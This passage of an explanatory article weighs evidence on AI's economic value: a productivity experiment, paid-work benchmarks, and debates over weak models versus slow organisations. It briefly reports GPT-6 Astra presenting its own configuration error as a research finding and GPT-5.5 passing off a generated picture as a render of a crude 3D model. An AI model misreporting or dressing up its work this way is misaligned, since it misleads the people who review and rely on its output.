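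Average pay per minute also gives a lot of weight to people who finish very quickly. Average time per task fell by only 6%, which could be chance. Suppose two people each take 25 minutes to do a $15 task, earning $0.60 a minute. If AI cuts one person's time to 5 minutes and the other takes 42, average time falls by 6%, but average pay per minute rises to $1.68. AI seems to have saved some participants a lot of time and others little or none.

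Participants took 8% less time for each year later that their model came out. But Merali counted the group without AI as if its model dated from November 2022, so part of this trend is the difference between having AI and not having it.

Among people who had AI, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6.3% fall in time. This result is much less certain. If compute made no difference, chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 31% of the time. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly progress to compute and 44% to better methods, so that split is uncertain too.

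Still, of all the studies' figures, these come closest to converting loss into working time. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a developer who uses ten times as much compute, and divides it well between model size and training text, removes about a third of the avoidable loss. If Merali's estimate is right, that reduction saves a professional about a minute and a half on a 26-minute task.

Merali extrapolates to the whole US economy and estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) by labour's share of costs (57%) and an average gain per task of 175%. Merali gets the 175% by starting from the 81% gain in base pay and adding five more years of 8% time savings. Starting from the unadjusted 50% instead lowers the result to about 14.5%.

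The gains also depended on the kind of work. AI raised pay by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks, but by only $0.34 on tasks that needed other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The models were at a disadvantage on these tasks because participants could use them only through a text chat with few tools, and had to move every result between the chat and the other programs themselves.

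Merali's experiment gives little reason to think that progress is slower on tasks with tools than on analytical tasks. Time on analytical tasks fell by 10.7% per year of model progress, and time on tasks with tools fell by 4.8%, but both figures were about 10% after Merali adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

### Better drafts, but no better final work

Merali also had models do the analytical tasks alone, and the same kind of graders marked the results. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by 0.51 points. The strongest models averaged over 6 out of 7, while people without AI averaged 3.52.

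People who worked with AI averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. The weakest models scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, so their users added more than half a point, but the strongest scored 5 to 6 alone, so their users made the work worse.

Merali suggests that people stop once the work reaches a standard they are happy with. This doesn't fit the incentives very well, since a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay and most of the strongest models' unedited answers would probably have earned it. Perhaps participants couldn't tell how good the answers were. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, they would have had better predictions but no better judgement. They may also have asked for help with parts of a task instead of pasting in the whole brief. They rated how much they had used the model at only 3.6 out of 5 on average.

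The weaker models in this experiment matter most for the comparison with n-gram models. Participants got the whole gain in quality from a model whose drafts were about as good as their own work. Better models made them faster but didn't improve quality further. So a large part of an LLM's value in this experiment came from producing text that a professional could edit instead of having to throw away. An n-gram generator can't produce such text for any task of this length.

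All 13 models were released before the end of 2025, and Merali's tasks took an hour at most. More recent evidence comes from tests in which models work on their own for hours with a full set of tools.

### Benchmarks modelled on paid work

Most AI tests use questions that nobody would pay to have answered. Three recent collections of tasks are meant to represent paid work instead. OpenAI's GDPval takes its tasks from occupations in the largest US industries. The Remote Labor Index, from *Remote Labor Index* by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), is built from freelance projects. The third is EconEvals, from *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* by Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026). *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* by Brand and Burnham (2026) reviews the first two.

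| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | EconEvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts for 44 occupations | 240 finished projects | 226 sets of 50 requests to a chatbot |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours | not measured |
| Grading | Experts compare the output with a professional's | People decide whether a client would accept the output | An LLM compares each answer with one from an older model |
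| Best result | 74% as good or better (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 41.3% accepted (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | gpt-oss-120b, first of ten models |

Only the Remote Labor Index consists mainly of work that clients had bought. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work, including the client's brief and files. The projects range from ring designs and floor plans to animated advertisements and data analysis. The average project cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's.

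When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. By the following summer, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the score of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

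Some of the improvement came from the software around the models. The summer tests gave each agent a computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The first tests had allowed one hour, according to Brand and Burnham. Merali's participants got no clear benefit from chat models on tasks with tools, so the change in about a year is large, but an agent's score without human help doesn't show how much it would speed up a person. Nobody seems to have repeated Merali's experiment with agents of this kind.

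The scores also allow a rough check against the break-even rule. At a success rate of 15.8%, an average attempt at a $633 project produces $100 worth of accepted work. The researchers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, so an attempt that used the full budget would lose money even if checking were free. At 41.3%, the same attempt produces $261 worth. (This assumes that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects.)

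Checking a model's work takes considerable effort. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files as a client would, and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on earlier models. It then passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people had passed 8.3%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 17.9% and 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model but came from an image generator. A reviewer would have to open the 3D file to notice that the model was a crude, untextured shape.

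Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client, takes time to show results (such as improving a site's search ranking), or produces something evaluators could not inspect in a web browser. This last rule excluded most back-end web programming. The index therefore leans towards pictures, video and sound. Models have been weaker at these than at text, so the scores probably understate what the same models can do in an office.

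GDPval, by contrast, leans towards research and writing. Typical tasks are preparing a quote for medical equipment or compiling a report on an insurance claim. The instructions contain everything the model needs or specify what to look for. This removes much of the difficulty of real office work, where people have to find the right files, ask what the client meant and remember company policy. About 5% of the tasks require an outlook on a period that has since passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened. A high score is good evidence that a model can do a well-described task, but weaker evidence that it could do the whole job.

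*APEX-Agents*, a set of 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, recreates some of the clutter of real work by including irrelevant files on the computer. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has since scored 75.5% on a revised version, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

EconEvals covers the widest range of work, but its tasks are the furthest from paid work. Wan and colleagues sorted 4.5 million public chatbot conversations into the 2,087 work activities that the US Department of Labor lists. Only 143 activities yielded 50 suitable requests each, so an LLM wrote requests for others. All the tasks are single requests to a chatbot, and the ten models are from 2025 or earlier. Automated grading matters less here than it would for the Remote Labor Index, because EconEvals only ranks models. The automated judge that graded Remote Labor Index work far too generously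 still put the models in nearly the right order. EconEvals' occupation scores agreed moderately well with GDPval's (a rank correlation of 0.67). Writing its tasks cost under $1,000, compared with over $500,000 for GDPval.

Wan and colleagues also estimated how much time a chatbot could save. They had an LLM play a worker, divide each task into steps and estimate the saving on each one. By this method, chatbots could save at least a quarter of the time on half or more of the tasks in 47% of occupations. An older method, which rates whole tasks against a list of AI abilities, gives 69%. For taking restaurant bookings, the older method predicts a saving of 80 to 100% and the step-by-step method at most 25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's waiting list can't update it. Neither method involved timing real workers.

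### Weak models or slow organisations

People who find the economic effects of AI disappointing disagree about the cause. Some think the models still aren't good enough to do whole jobs. Others think the models are good enough, but the need for review, limited demand and company procedures hold back the benefits.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue for the first explanation in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave AI agents regular tasks from their own research group, such as planning a study or designing a graphic, and graded the work by the standards they apply to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but the group would have rejected or revised every output. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.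 An error like that takes an expert time to find, and it could ruin the study if nobody does. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models also fell short of the staff standard.

On this view, a model's value rises in jumps, as it does under strict scoring. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and the group now partly automates that step. A model that met 90% of the requirements would have saved much less work, because someone would still have had to inspect every chart.

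The second explanation is that slow stages elsewhere can limit the gains from even a very capable model. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed for a software release, and design, testing, review and approval take the rest. If AI doubles the speed of writing code and nothing else changes, the team can produce 25% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the team could produce only 67% more. But a small rise in releases could also mean that much of the extra code was poor or unnecessary, so researchers can't tell from such totals whether the cause is a weak model or a slow organisation.

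The best evidence for the second explanation is Merali's finding on quality, because it measures the models and the assisted workers on the same tasks. The models improved by several grades and the finished work didn't improve at all, so weak models can't be why the work stayed the same. The evidence from Wan and colleagues is more indirect. Their method predicts a saving of at least a quarter on some tasks, but 79% of those tasks show little or no use of Claude. Some of those workers may use another company's product, and some of the predicted savings may not exist. But Wan and colleagues also sorted the reasons why other tasks would benefit little, and privacy rules and closed company systems were prominent among the reasons that better models would not remove. For example, a better model doesn't help with patient records if a hospital forbids staff to paste them in.

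Weak models were clearly the main limit on complete freelance projects in 2025, when clients would have refused 97 out of 100 deliveries. They still account for most failures now that the success rate is 41%. For short analytical reports, what people did with the models' output mattered more than how weak the models were.

The two limits also affect each other. Suppose a reviewer can check ten code changes a day and half of the model's changes are good enough. The team can release five a day, however fast the model writes. With a model whose changes are good enough nine times out of ten, the team can release nine a day with no extra reviewing. This is another reason why a Markov generator's speed and low cost are worth so little when review is the slowest stage.

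Review can also take people less effort when a program does it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. No mathematician had to read each step to know that it was valid. The same announcement mentions software migrations that engineers could not otherwise have completed. Brand and Burnham expect other office workers to follow programmers in spending less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

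Demand is harder to speed up because people have limited time to try new programs. The price of the best models also limits where they are worth using. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks already don't justify the cost of Fable 5.2. It criticises GDPval for choosing tasks by industries' share of the economy rather than by where the best models make the most difference. GDPx covers fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, where one better answer can be worth a great deal.

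Clients can also start ordering work they did not order before. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours, and that clients were asking for new combinations of skills. Those clients may have had bigger plans from the start. But if cheap text and code lead people to commission work they once would have thought too expensive, studies that time workers on familiar tasks will not measure that part of the value.
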